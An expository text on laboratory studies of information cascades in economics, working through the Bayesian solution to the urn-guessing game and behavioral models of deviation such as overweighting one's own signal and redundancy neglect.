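# Do People Learn Optimally from Others' Choices? Laboratory Evidence Against a Bayesian Benchmark

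## The guessing game and its Bayesian solution

Social learning means updating one's beliefs by watching what other people choose, seeing how their choices turn out, or talking with them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of theory, gives the example of patients who turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Following others like this can be sensible because they may know something, but it can also be a mistake because they may have been following someone too.

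Outside the laboratory, it is hard to determine how much weight other people's choices deserve, because an observer rarely knows what information those people had. A restaurant may be full because forty diners each had a good tip, or because one had a tip and thirty-nine followed. Economists therefore study a small artificial game in which the experimenter controls all the information, so probability theory gives an exact answer to compare with what people do. Anderson and Holt (1997) reported an early and widely copied version in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*.

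### The game

Urn A holds two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B holds one marked a and two marked b. The experimenter picks one urn by a fair coin toss and does not say which. Participants then come forward one at a time in a random order. Each draws a ball from the chosen urn, looks at it in private, puts it back, and announces a guess, A or B, which everyone later in the line can see. After the last guess, the experimenter reveals the urn and pays a fixed prize to everyone who guessed right. Then a new round starts with a new toss and a new order.

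The prize depends only on a participant's own guess and the true urn. Participants earn nothing extra by agreeing with others or misleading those who guess later, so a participant who wants money should guess the urn that is more likely. All participants know what the urns contain.

The urn in use is the *state*. The ball is a *private signal*, a clue that only one participant sees. The *signal precision*, q, is the probability that a signal points to the true state, which is 2/3 here. The *history* is the string of earlier guesses a participant can see before guessing, such as AAB.

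### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds for A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so the coin toss starts everyone at 1:1, and odds of 2:1 mean a probability of 2/3. Under Bayes' rule, a new clue multiplies the odds by its strength:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if the urn is A ÷ chance of the clue if the urn is B)

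An a ball turns up two times in three from urn A and one time in three from urn B, so its strength as evidence for A is 2. A b ball's strength is 1/2. In general, a signal that is correct with probability q has strength q/(1−q) in favor of the urn it points to. The strengths of independent signals multiply, so an a and a b cancel and only the difference between their numbers matters. Three a's and one b give odds of 4:1 in favor of A, a probability of 4/5.

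A Bayesian player weighs other people's guesses with the same formula. The strength of a guess of A is the chance that this person, in this position, would guess A if the urn were A, divided by the chance that they would guess A if the urn were B. A guess is evidence only through what it reveals about the ball that person drew, and most of the analysis below follows from this.

### How a cascade starts

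The first person has only their own ball to go on. An a ball gives 2:1 odds for A and a b ball gives 2:1 odds for B, so the best guess matches the ball. Everyone later in the line can therefore infer the first ball from the first guess.

Suppose the first person guessed A. The second person then starts from odds of 2:1 in favor of A. Drawing an a raises the odds to 4:1, while drawing a b brings them back to 1:1, where both guesses are equally good. How people guess at even odds matters a good deal for those who come after them. For now, we assume they follow their own ball. A decent argument for this is that if the first person might have made a mistake, the first guess is slightly weaker evidence than one's own ball. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues note in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that this is the only tie rule consistent with the theory once it allows for tiny accidental errors.

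Under that rule the second guess reveals the second ball just as the first guess revealed the first. A third person who sees AA knows that both balls were a's, and puts the odds at 4:1 in favor of A before drawing. Drawing an a raises the odds to 8:1, and drawing a b lowers them to 2:1, still in favor of A. So the third person should guess A even after drawing a b. This is *contradicting one's signal*, which means guessing the state that one's own signal is evidence against. Doing so gives the third person a 2/3 chance of being right, the same chance the first person has when following a single ball.

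The fourth person sees AAA. The third person would have guessed A whichever ball they drew, so that guess has probability 1 under either urn, and its strength is 1. The odds in favor of urn A therefore remain 4:1 before the fourth draw and fall to 2:1 if the fourth person draws a b. The fourth person should also guess A whichever ball they draw, so their guess reveals nothing to the fifth, who faces the same odds. After a hundred A's in a row, a person who draws a b still has odds of 2:1.

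| Guesses seen | Own ball | Odds for A | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 2:1 | A |
| A | a | 4:1 | A |
| A | b | 1:1 | either |
| AB | b | 1:2 | B |
| AA | b | 2:1 | A |
| AAA | b | 2:1 | A |
| one hundred A's | b | 2:1 | A |

Someone who instead treated every guess as a new, independent draw would put the odds of A at 1,024:1 after seeing ten A's, or 512:1 after also drawing a b. This error is called *redundancy neglect*.

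If the first two guesses disagree, they reveal one a and one b, which cancel, so the third person is in the same position as the first. Copying is best once one letter leads by two guesses, so after ABAA the fifth person should guess A whichever ball they draw.

The third person's best guess does not depend on the tie rule above, but its margin over the other guess does. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, assumed that people at even odds toss a coin. After a first guess of A, the second person may then guess A because they drew an a, or because they drew a b and the toss favored A. The chance of that guess is 5/6 if the urn is A and 2/3 if it is B, so it multiplies the odds on A by only 5/4. The odds after AA are 2 × 5/4, or 5:2, and a third person who draws a b is left with odds of 5:4, a probability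 of about 56 percent. Copying is still the better guess, but a third person who refuses to copy may be only slightly less likely to be right.

If people at even odds always copied, the second guess would reveal nothing, and a third person who drew a b would also be at even odds. Goeree and colleagues conclude that any sequence of guesses fits some equilibrium for some set of signals, so guesses alone, without knowledge of the balls, cannot refute the theory. For example, the history AAAB is consistent with perfect play if the second and third people copied while indifferent and the fourth drew a b and followed it, even though it looks like a clear mistake by somebody.

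### Cascades and herds

An *information cascade* is a situation in which the best guess is the same whatever one's private signal, so guesses stop revealing signals. A *herd* is a run of people making the same guess, whether or not they are ignoring their signals. A herd can occur without a cascade, though the two words are often used as synonyms. For example, six A's in a row can occur because six people each drew an a, which happens about 9 percent of the time when the urn is A, but an outside observer would see the same six guesses in a cascade.

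In a cascade that starts with AA, a participant who draws an a would guess A anyway. Only those who draw a b show whether they will set their own clue aside, and only the experimenter can tell who drew a b.

### How often the crowd is wrong

Suppose the urn is A and players break ties by guessing the urn that matches their own ball. Until a cascade starts, every guess reveals a ball. The first two balls are both a with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which starts a cascade on A, and both b with probability 1/9, which starts a cascade on B. They differ with probability 4/9, in which case the odds return to 1:1 and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is 1/5. For any precision q, this chance is (1−q)² ÷ (q² + (1−q)²).

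The probability that a cascade has started is already 5/9 after two guesses, and it rises to 80 percent after four and 91 percent after six. Once a cascade starts, accuracy stays at 80 percent no matter how many more people guess.

Goeree and colleagues give a formula that covers every tie rule. If people at even odds follow their own signal with probability β, the chance of a wrong cascade is

(1−q)(1−βq) ÷ (1−2βq(1−q))

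With β = 1 and q = 2/3 this is 1/5. With a coin toss, β = 1/2, it rises to 2/7.

If people could see one another's balls as well as their guesses, no information would be lost. Someone who rightly copied the others would still add a ball for later guessers to see, and a long enough run of contrary balls would change the crowd's guess. The share of correct guesses would gradually approach 100 percent. The table compares a person guessing alone, a late guesser in a long line under each tie rule, and a person who can see 21 balls.

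| Signal precision q | Alone | Long line, ties by coin toss | Long line, ties by own ball | 21 balls in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 56% | 57% | 61% | 70% |
| 2/3 | 67% | 71% | 80% | 94% |
| 3/4 | 75% | 81% | 90% | 99% |

When five people show each other their balls, they guess correctly 79 percent of the time at q = 2/3, and seven people do so 83 percent of the time. A line of a thousand perfect Bayesians who see only guesses therefore does about as well as five or six people who share their balls. This is also roughly true at the other two precisions.

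The shortfall is larger when people at even odds toss a coin. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues finds that watching others' guesses always delivers less than half of the improvement over guessing alone that full pooling would bring. At q = 2/3 the share is one-seventh with coin tosses and two-fifths if people at even odds stick to their own ball. Sticking to their own ball doesn't lower their chance of guessing right, and it helps everyone who guesses after them. The survey concludes more generally that mild overconfidence in one's own information can make a group better informed. This makes it harder to judge participants who lean toward their own signals, because a choice that costs them money may earn money for others.

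Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this waste with a hundred people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone initially believes that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Ninety-nine people have private signals for B, and one, who chooses first, has a signal for A. The first person enters A. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so the second follows the initial belief and also enters A. The second would have chosen A with either signal, so the third learns nothing from that choice and does the same, and all hundred eat at A. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have known of two signals for B and one for A and chosen B, as would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm the second person does to the rest a herd externality, and shows that a population might agree beforehand to keep the first few choosers from seeing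 one another's choices.

Banerjee published his paper in August 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published theirs in October. They had reached the idea independently. Banerjee called it herd behavior, and the term "cascade" comes from the October paper.

### Why a cascade is fragile

A cascade does not get stronger as it gets longer, because it rests on the first few guesses. In the urn game, if people break ties by following their own ball, the odds are 4:1 for A after two A guesses and still 4:1 after fifty. If the experimenter then draws another ball and shows everybody that it is a b, the odds fall to 2:1. The next person to draw a b faces even odds, follows the ball, and guesses B. Guesses carry information again, so the crowd may end up guessing the other urn.

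With coin tosses, an even weaker clue is enough. The odds in the cascade are only 5:2 for A, and a person who draws a b has odds of 5:4 for A. Any public clue for B with a strength above 5/4 tips that person toward B, and a clue that is right 56 percent of the time is strong enough. A single ball is right 67 percent of the time. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows more generally that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade of any length. They contrast cascades with conformity that comes from punishment of deviants or from the benefits of doing what others do. That kind of conformity becomes harder to dislodge as more people join.

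Occasional public news also corrects many wrong cascades. In their calculations for q = 0.75, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 when no public signals arrive, 0.86 when an average of one arrives among the thousand people, and 0.98 when an average of ten do. A latecomer with better private information can have the same effect, as long as the others know that this person is better informed.

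Because of this fragility, experimenters can test more than the third guess. A Bayesian should abandon a run of fifty identical guesses as readily as a run of two, whereas someone who just counts earlier guesses should find the run of fifty much harder to leave.

### Richer signals and richer choices

The sharp division between learning and no learning depends on the game having only two kinds of ball and two possible guesses.

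In the urn game nobody's clue is ever stronger than 2:1, so once the earlier guesses favor one urn by more than that, no single draw can overturn them. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analyzed clues that vary in strength. If there is a limit on how strong a clue can be, the crowd can settle permanently on the wrong answer. Without a limit, the crowd eventually gets the answer right, because someone will receive a clue strong enough to break any mistaken run. Everyone knows that such a person would have broken the run, so each further conforming guess is a little more evidence that the run is correct.

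When clues vary by many grades up to a maximum strength, people may herd on one guess without any of them being in a cascade, since each would still have dissented with a strong enough clue. Each conforming guess reveals slightly less than the one before, and the odds approach a limit without reaching it. As Smith and Sørensen (1996) put it in a draft with the same title, "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must." In a laboratory line of six or twenty people with graded clues, a longer run therefore deserves more weight than a shorter one, though never as much as a head count would give it.

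A wider range of choices matters in a similar way. Suppose participants state their probability that the urn is A instead of naming an urn, and earn more the more accurate they are. The first person, having drawn an a, says 2/3. The second person then says 4/5 after drawing an a, or 1/2 after drawing a b. Each answer reveals the ball that person drew, so the group learns as fast as if everyone could see the balls. The economist In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades are always possible when people choose from a finite set of actions, a result the 2021 survey summarizes. When people can adjust their actions to every small change in belief, the group ordinarily converges on the truth.

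Two exceptions show that herding depends on whether actions respond to signals, which the number of options predicts only roughly. In Banerjee's formal model, people can choose any point on a line, yet they herd because only the exactly correct point earns a payoff. In the survey's own example, people with q = 0.7 can choose only 0, 1/2 or 1, and their loss grows with the square of the distance between their action and the truth. The first person picks 1/2 with either signal because the extremes risk too large a loss, so the choice reveals nothing and a cascade on 1/2 starts at once. If only 0 and 1 were available, the first choice would have revealed the signal.

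### Two benchmarks

The solution so far assumes that everyone applies Bayes' rule without error, that everyone knows that everyone else does, and so on. The best guess under this assumption is the *equilibrium benchmark*. It is convenient because one can calculate it from the contents of the urns before the experiment begins.

Participants sometimes name the wrong urn by accident, which makes their guesses weaker evidence. Suppose the first two people follow their own balls but make this mistake with probability e. A guess of A then has a strength of (2−e)/(1+e) instead of 2. At e = 0.1 the strength is 1.73, and a third person who sees AA and draws a b has odds of about 1.5:1 for A, so copying is still right. Once e passes about 0.24, the odds drop below 1:1 and the third person should follow the b, but the equilibrium benchmark would still score a guess of B as an error.

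Mistakes can also make guesses more informative than they are in equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues report that in Anderson and Holt's data, people whose ball contradicted a cascade guessed against it over a quarter of the time, while those whose ball agreed with it did so nearly 5 percent of the time. If a third person who has seen AA guesses against the cascade at these rates, rounded to 25 and 5 percent, a third A has a strength of about 1.08, so a longer run is slightly stronger evidence. A third-place B has a strength of nearly 1.6 in favor of urn B, because someone who guesses against the cascade is much more likely to be holding a b.

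Bayesian theory doesn't settle how to interpret such a B, since perfect Bayesians would never produce it. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues adopts the convention that later people treat a deviator as having made the correct choice, which amounts to ignoring the B. Suppose a fifth person sees AABB and draws a b. By that convention, the odds are still 2:1 for A. But if the third and fourth people behaved at the rates above, their B guesses lower the odds from 4:1 to about 1.6:1, and the b lowers them to 0.8:1, so B is the better guess.

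The *empirical benchmark* is the guess that pays best given how earlier participants in the experiment actually behaved. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, calls this guess empirically optimal. As before, the formula multiplies the starting odds by the strength of one's own signal and the strength of each earlier guess, except that the strength of each guess now comes from how often people with each signal made it after that history. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, set this out and argue that the formula should use the true starting odds and signal precision, because participants know them, and that only the behavior of others needs estimating.

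Both benchmarks are somewhat unfair to participants. The equilibrium benchmark assumes more trust in the other players than their play justifies. The empirical benchmark requires knowing how often others err in each situation, which the experimenter calculates afterward from many rounds, only a few of which a participant has seen. Departing from the equilibrium benchmark may be sensible caution about the earlier players, but departing from the empirical benchmark loses money on average, whatever the reason.

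## Models of how people might depart from the Bayesian solution

To choose well in the urn game, a person has to judge how strong each earlier guess is as evidence, judge how strong their own ball is, multiply these strengths together, and name the more likely urn. People can go wrong at any of these steps, and economists have modeled each mistake. Several models predict the same guesses in the standard game for different reasons, so we need the formulas to see where their predictions differ. The examples below use q = 2/3.

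### The quantal response model

A *quantal response model* assumes that people make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and know that everyone else does the same. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed the idea for games in general in the 1990s, and Goeree and colleagues applied it to the urn game. Let π be the probability that the urn is A, given the history and the person's own ball. If a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing, guessing A pays π on average and guessing B pays 1−π. The model's rule is

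chance of guessing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

The term 1−2π is how much more B is expected to pay than A, and λ measures how strongly people respond to that difference. At λ = 0, they choose A or B with equal probability whatever they know. As λ grows, their guesses approach those of a perfect Bayesian. When the odds are exactly even, they choose each option with equal probability for any λ.

With λ = 6, close to the value that Goeree and colleagues estimated from their own data, a first person who draws an a guesses A 88 percent of the time. Everyone knows that this person guesses B the other 12 percent of the time, so a first guess of A multiplies the odds for A by 1.68 instead of 2. A second person who sees that A and draws a b has odds of 0.84:1 for A, and guesses A 37 percent of the time. The second guess is even weaker evidence, because it depends on the first guess as well as on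 the second ball. A third person who sees AA and draws a b has odds of only 1.13:1 for A, and guesses A 59 percent of the time. For a person who draws a b, the chance of guessing A rises to 77 percent after four A's and 89 percent after ten.

No cascade starts in this model, because each guess depends at least a little on the ball. Every further A adds some evidence, and a B adds a lot. After four A's, a guess of B has a strength of 1.84 in favor of urn B, nearly that of a ball. Goeree and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if the line is long enough. The model also implies that wrong runs are shorter than right ones and reverse more often.

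The model predicts that people copy less than in the equilibrium benchmark, mostly after short runs. It predicts no bias relative to the empirical benchmark, because people make whichever guess pays more over half the time. If most people keep their own signal in situations where copying pays better, the model is wrong, however noisy people are. The model also fits poorly when the odds are even. With λ = 6, it predicts that a second person whose ball contradicts the first guess will follow the ball 63 percent of the time, but Goeree and colleagues found that about 85 percent of people whose ball exactly offset the earlier guesses followed the ball.

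### Own-signal overweighting

Goeree and colleagues therefore added a bias toward one's own signal, which they model as counting one ball as if it were α balls:

odds = odds from the history × (strength of own signal)^α

The exponent α is the *signal weight*. A Bayesian has a weight of 1, and a person with a weight above 1 overweights their own signal. Someone with a weight of 0 ignores their signal and always follows the others.

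Suppose nobody makes random errors, and a person sees AA and draws a b. The history puts the odds in favor of A at 4:1, so a person who gives their own ball a weight of α ends up with odds of 4 ÷ 2^α. These are 2:1 when α is 1, 1:1 when α is 2, and 1:2 when α is 3, so the bias can change this guess only if it at least doubles the weight on the person's own ball. In general, people guess against their own ball only when the lead among guesses that reveal balls is larger than α.

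Overweighting one's own draw delays cascades and makes them more reliable. If everyone gives their own draw a weight of 2.5 and everyone knows it, the third person follows a b even after AA, so the third guess reveals the third ball. People start copying only when one guess leads by three, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 1/5 to 1/9. But a third person who draws b after AA is right one time in three, instead of the two times in three that copying would give.

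People probably differ in how much weight they give their own signals. *Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) analyzes a population in which half the people are Bayesians and the rest are split equally among weights of 0, 2 and 3. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody knows anyone else's type. After AA, the Bayesians and the people with a weight of 0 guess A whatever they draw, while the others follow their own ball. At q = 2/3, a third A is then weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 8/7, while a B is as informative as a ball, because only a person holding a b would guess B. People with a weight of 2 who draw a b start copying after four A's, and those with a weight of 3 after fifteen. Even a perfect Bayesian should therefore trust a long run more than a short one in this population.

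There are two psychological explanations for α. One is overconfidence, in which people think their own information is better than it is. The other is base-rate neglect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1973 as the tendency to give too little weight to what one knew before the latest evidence. In the urn game, that prior knowledge is the history. If people make no random errors, guesses alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A person who counts their own ball twice always makes the same guess as a person who counts everybody else's evidence at half strength, because the first person's odds are the square of the second's, and raising odds to a power never moves them across 1:1.

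Stated probabilities can distinguish people who overweight their own signal from people who only neglect the history. The first person in line has no history to neglect, so a person of the second type who draws an a correctly says that the chance of A is 2/3. A person who puts a weight of 2 on their own signal says 4/5.

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, doubt the overconfidence explanation. They know of no evidence that people think their own random draw from an urn is better than someone else's draw from the same urn. They suspect instead that people fail to connect what others do with what others know, an error they call *cursedness*. A fully cursed player learns nothing from earlier guesses and always follows their own ball, while a partly cursed player learns too little from those guesses. In the standard game this looks just like overweighting,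 except that cursedness predicts no error by the first guesser.

### False beliefs about how often others err

A person can also follow their own signal because they think the people ahead of them are careless. The quantal response model rules this out by assuming that everyone knows the true λ. Goeree and colleagues also fitted a version proposed by the economist Georg Weizsäcker, which has one λ for how people act and another for how they believe others act.

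The third person's problem shows how much this can matter. If the first two people name the wrong urn by mistake 10 percent of the time, a third person who sees AA and draws a b faces odds of about 1.5:1 for A, as before, so copying has a 60 percent chance of being right.

Suppose mistakes really happen that often, but the third person believes they happen 30 percent of the time. Each A then seems to have a strength of 1.31 instead of 1.73, so two A's seem to put the odds at 1.71:1. After the b, the odds to this person are 0.86:1, and the best guess is B.

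This person applies Bayes' rule correctly and gives their own ball the right weight. Their only error is a false belief about two strangers, which cuts their chance of being right from 60 percent to 40 percent. So distrust alone can produce behavior that looks like overconfidence.

It doesn't take much distrust, since a believed error rate of about 24 percent is enough. A participant who has just heard the instructions and watched other students click through a practice round might well think that a quarter of them are confused. Participants may also have no particular rate in mind and consider several possible rates.

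Distrust should matter less as the run gets longer, because many unreliable choices together are still informative. If everyone shares the belief that the error rate is 30 percent, the third person also follows their own ball, so a third A adds information. A fourth person who sees AAA and draws a b has odds of 1.1:1 in favor of A and copies the others.

An experimenter could separate distrust from own-signal overweighting by showing people the balls drawn earlier instead of the earlier guesses. Distrustful people should then behave like Bayesians, because the draws don't depend on anyone else's judgment, while people who overweight their own draw should still do so. Experiments that show only guesses provide little evidence of distrust. When Goeree and colleagues allowed for both distrust and overweighting, the believed and actual values of λ were almost the same.

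### Limited depth of reasoning

To interpret a guess properly, a person has to work out how the guesser interpreted earlier guesses, which depends on how those guessers interpreted still earlier ones. Most people probably don't carry this reasoning very far. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, let the error rate differ at each step of this chain. In their model, λ₁ describes how precisely a person responds to their own beliefs. The person thinks that their predecessors respond with precision λ₂, and that those predecessors attributed precision λ₃ to the people before them, and so on.

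Several of the models above are special cases. If every λ is infinite, the person is a perfect Bayesian who believes everyone else is too. If all the λ's are equal and finite, the result is the quantal response model. If λ₂ is zero, the person thinks earlier guesses were random and follows their own ball. If λ₁ and λ₂ are large but λ₃ is zero, the person thinks predecessors were competent but learned nothing from the guesses before theirs, and so treats each guess as if it revealed that predecessor's own ball.

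Kübler and Weizsäcker conclude that people's inferences get noisier at each step of reasoning and that people reason through only short chains. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, fitted the same model and found somewhat longer chains. They estimated that people with ordinary signals gave too little weight to early guesses, which reveal the balls drawn, and too much to guesses inside a cascade, which reveal nothing.

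So one person can make both errors, depending on the length of the run. Someone who believes that earlier guessers err 30 percent of the time, and who also forgets that they had seen one another's guesses, gives every A a strength of 1.31. After two A's and a private b, this person's odds on A are 0.86:1, and they wrongly refuse to copy. With a private b, the odds are 2.5:1 after six A's and 7.3:1 after ten, well above the equilibrium figure of 2:1.

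Penczynski (2016), in *The Nature of Social Learning*, sorts players into levels instead of estimating error rates. A level-0 player guesses at random. Players at each higher level are almost certain that everyone else is one level below them.

- A level-1 player thinks the others guess at random, so they follow their own ball.
- A level-2 player thinks the others follow their own balls, so they count each guess as a ball.
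- A level-3 player thinks the others count guesses, so they see that somebody who guessed A after AA would have done so with either ball, and ignore that guess.

The level-3 player has the same beliefs as a Bayesian as long as nobody breaks a run. The level-2 player has different beliefs but makes the same guesses as the level-3 player, because both start copying at a lead of two. Penczynski argues that researchers therefore can't use standard guessing data to distinguish people who understand that others copied from people who have never thought about it.

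Counting every guess as a separate draw can lead to a different guess than Bayesian reasoning after a run has broken, though laboratory sequences seldom produce a history in which it does. Suppose a person sees AAAABB and draws a b. If she counts every guess, four A's against two B's and her own b give odds of 2:1 for A. If she realizes that the third and fourth A's were probably copies, and that both B's came from people holding b's, she has two a's against three b's and should guess B.

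In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, players believe that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. Because some people in the mixture guess at random, the higher-level players discount the choices they see. In practice, this makes the model hard to distinguish from quantal response.

### Redundancy neglect

The level-2 player commits *redundancy neglect* in its most extreme form, which Eyster and Rabin (2010) call best response trailing naive inference. Each person gives the best response to the belief that every predecessor acted on their own private signal alone. Eyster and Rabin attribute this error to inattention, arguing that naive people fail to think through how others use what they see, but would not insist, if asked, that others ignore it. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give the example of a consumer who takes each buyer of a popular product to have independent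 good news about it, and so thinks too highly of the product.

Suppose a person sees AAAA, draws a b, and treats every guess as a new signal. They multiply 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/2 and get odds of 8:1 for A, a probability of 89 percent. The correct odds are 2:1, a probability of 67 percent, because the last two guesses added no information.

Both people guess A, which is the best guess, so their guesses don't reveal the naive person's mistake. Detecting it requires giving people stronger evidence of their own. If they drew three balls and all three were b's, the correct odds of A would be 1:2 and the best guess would be B, but the naive person would still put the odds at 2:1 for A.

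The table shows the odds for A held by someone who draws a single b after an unbroken run of A's.

| Guesses seen | Equilibrium benchmark | Quantal response, λ = 6 | Thinks others err 30% of the time, counts every guess | Counts every guess at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2:1 | 1.1:1 | 0.9:1 | 2:1 |
| AAA | 2:1 | 1.3:1 | 1.1:1 | 4:1 |
| AAAA | 2:1 | 1.5:1 | 1.5:1 | 8:1 |
| six A's | 2:1 | 1.7:1 | 2.5:1 | 32:1 |
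| ten A's | 2:1 | 2.1:1 | 7.3:1 | 512:1 |

The quantal response column also rises, because in that model each additional guess carries a little information. A person who trusts a run of ten more than a run of two is therefore not necessarily making a mistake; it depends on how much more they trust it.

Redundancy neglect does far more damage when people state probabilities. A Bayesian uses only the latest statement, which already contains all the earlier evidence, and adds their own signal. A naive player treats every statement as separate evidence. Writing s₁, s₂ and so on for the strengths of the signals, Eyster and Rabin's formula for the odds that the fifth person states is

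s₅ × s₄ × s₃² × s₂⁴ × s₁⁸

where the correct odds are simply the product of the five strengths. The first signal counts twice for the third person, four times for the fourth and eight times for the fifth.

Suppose signals can come in any strength, so that no statement looks impossible, and that they all happen to be as strong as one ball. The first person draws an a and says 2/3. Everyone after that draws a b. The second person correctly says 1/2. The third person should conclude that the second drew a b, but a naive player assumes that anyone who says 1/2 has no information, so they combine the first person's 2/3 with their own b and also say 1/2. Everyone after them does the same. After one a and nineteen b's, the twentieth person still says 1/2, when the correct odds are more than 250,000:1 for B. If the first two people had both drawn a's, everyone else would have grown more and more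 certain of A, no matter how many b's followed.

Eyster and Rabin simulated a game with signals of every strength. Naive players ended up certain of the wrong state about 11 percent of the time. Among players who moved tenth, 11 percent of naive players gave the true state a probability of 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of Bayesians. The model's most distinctive prediction is that people will be confident and wrong this often. If both states are equally likely at the start, a Bayesian can be 99 percent sure of the wrong one at most about 1 percent of the time, whatever the rules about what players observe.

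Naive players can end up worse off by watching others, which never happens to Bayesians on average. If the penalty rises with the fourth power of the distance from the truth, a person who always says 1/2 loses 1/16 per round, while a naive player who moves late loses about 1/9.

Few people are likely to be this naive, and Eyster and Rabin say their model is too extreme to fit data closely. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin 2013, published 2014) gives a weaker definition of redundancy neglect. Suppose the last N people all state odds twice as high as before. A Bayesian in a single line doubles their own odds. A person neglects redundancy if, for some N and some c > 0, they multiply their odds by at least 2^(1+c). With N = 10 and c = 1, for example, they treat ten people as at least two independent sources.

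Eyster and Rabin prove that even a small c can make a group certain of the wrong state with positive probability, provided nobody ever counts another person's statement negatively. The result still holds if people also overweight their own signals. It also holds if they treat each statement as only half as informative as it is, so long as the statements together still count for too much. So evidence that people overweight their own signals relative to everyone else's doesn't rule out redundancy neglect, which mostly concerns the weight they give early signals relative to late ones.

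One of their examples shows how heavily Bayes' rule can require people to discount others' choices. Doctors see which drugs earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good drug cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. In one version, a doctor who has watched a first doctor and 31 followers stay with a drug should still abandon it after six failures of their own. Even a good drug fails four times in five, so only an unusually clear-headed doctor would do this.

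When people act at the same time, a Bayesian may have to start from a lower figure than anybody has stated. Suppose one person says 2/3, and then two others, who see that statement but not each other's, both say 1/2. Each of the two must have drawn a b, so a fourth person who sees all three statements should infer one a and two b's and start from 1/3. Eyster and Rabin call this *anti-imitation*, because the fourth person has to subtract the first statement, which the other two already include. A naive person starts from 2/3. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) used groups acting at the same time to test redundancy neglect directly.

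Redundancy neglect is different from being persuaded by repetition. A naive player who knows that everyone saw the same public clue doesn't count it again each time somebody acts on it, because they know those people had no other information. Someone swayed by sheer numbers would grow more confident with each person who acted on the clue. If each person can see only the one just before them, naive players behave exactly as Bayesians do, because they see only one action and so can't count the same information twice.

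### Which observations would separate the models

When someone with a b signal has seen two people guess A, their single guess is weak evidence about which model is right. Guessing B fits random error, overweighting one's own signal, distrust of earlier guesses, and cursedness, while guessing A fits both a Bayesian and someone who just counts guesses. The table lists the direction of each error relative to the equilibrium benchmark and an observation that would help to identify it.

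| Model | Too little copying? | Too much copying? | Observation that would separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | Yes, mostly after short runs | Only by accident | The better-paying guess is always the more common one |
| Own-signal overweighting | Yes, until the lead exceeds the signal weight | No | A first guesser who draws an a puts A above 2/3 |
| False belief that others err often | Yes, after short runs | No | The reluctance disappears when people see earlier balls instead of guesses |
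| Full cursedness, or level 1 | Yes, after runs of any length | No | The length of the run makes no difference |
| Redundancy neglect, or level 2 | No | Yes, against strong contrary evidence | Stated confidence keeps climbing during a cascade, far faster than random error can justify |
| Short chains of reasoning, with distrust | Yes, after short runs | Yes, after long runs | The same person keeps a weak signal after AA and abandons a strong one after ten A's |

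## Experiments that record only people's guesses

In the earliest experiments, researchers knew only which ball each person drew and which urn each person guessed. They had to infer from the guesses how much weight people gave to earlier guesses.

### Counting instead of Bayes' rule

Anderson and Holt ran twelve sessions of the urn game, each with six people playing 15 rounds. In nine of the sessions, participants saw only their own ball and the earlier guesses. In the other three, the experimenter also drew some balls for everyone to see.

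Three of the nine sessions used urns in which two of the three balls matched the urn. Anderson and Holt report that rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses favored one urn strongly enough to justify copying. Goeree and colleagues later reanalyzed the 45 rounds from these three sessions, counting a run as started once one urn led by two guesses. In 64 percent of rounds a run started and lasted through the sixth guess, and in 27 percent one started but broke.

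These guesses are weaker evidence for Bayes' rule than they appear, because participants may have made them just by counting. When every ball is equally strong evidence, the urn favored by more balls is always the more likely one. Someone who sees two earlier guesses of A, draws a b, and counts two against one will guess A, as a Bayesian would.

Counting can be distinguished from Bayes' rule only if a and b balls differ in strength as evidence. In the other six sessions, one in seven balls in urn A was a b, compared with two in seven in urn B. An a ball is therefore weak evidence for A, with a strength of (6/7) ÷ (5/7) = 1.2, while a b ball is evidence for B with a strength of 2. One b outweighs three a's, which have a combined strength of 1.73, but not four, which have 2.07.

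| Guesses seen | Own ball | Count of balls for A and B | Odds for A | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | a | 1 to 1 | 0.60:1 | B |
| AA | b | 2 to 1 | 0.72:1 | B |
| AAB | a | 3 to 1 | 0.86:1 | B |
| AAAA | b | 4 to 1 | 1.04:1 | A |

The AAB case is the hardest. Three of the four balls are a's, including the person's own, and the right guess is still B.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, obtained the original data and identified the 79 decisions in these sessions where counting and Bayes' rule give different answers. Participants made the Bayesian guess in 39 of them and the counting guess in 40. Following one's own ball fit more of the guesses than either rule, matching 52 of the 79.

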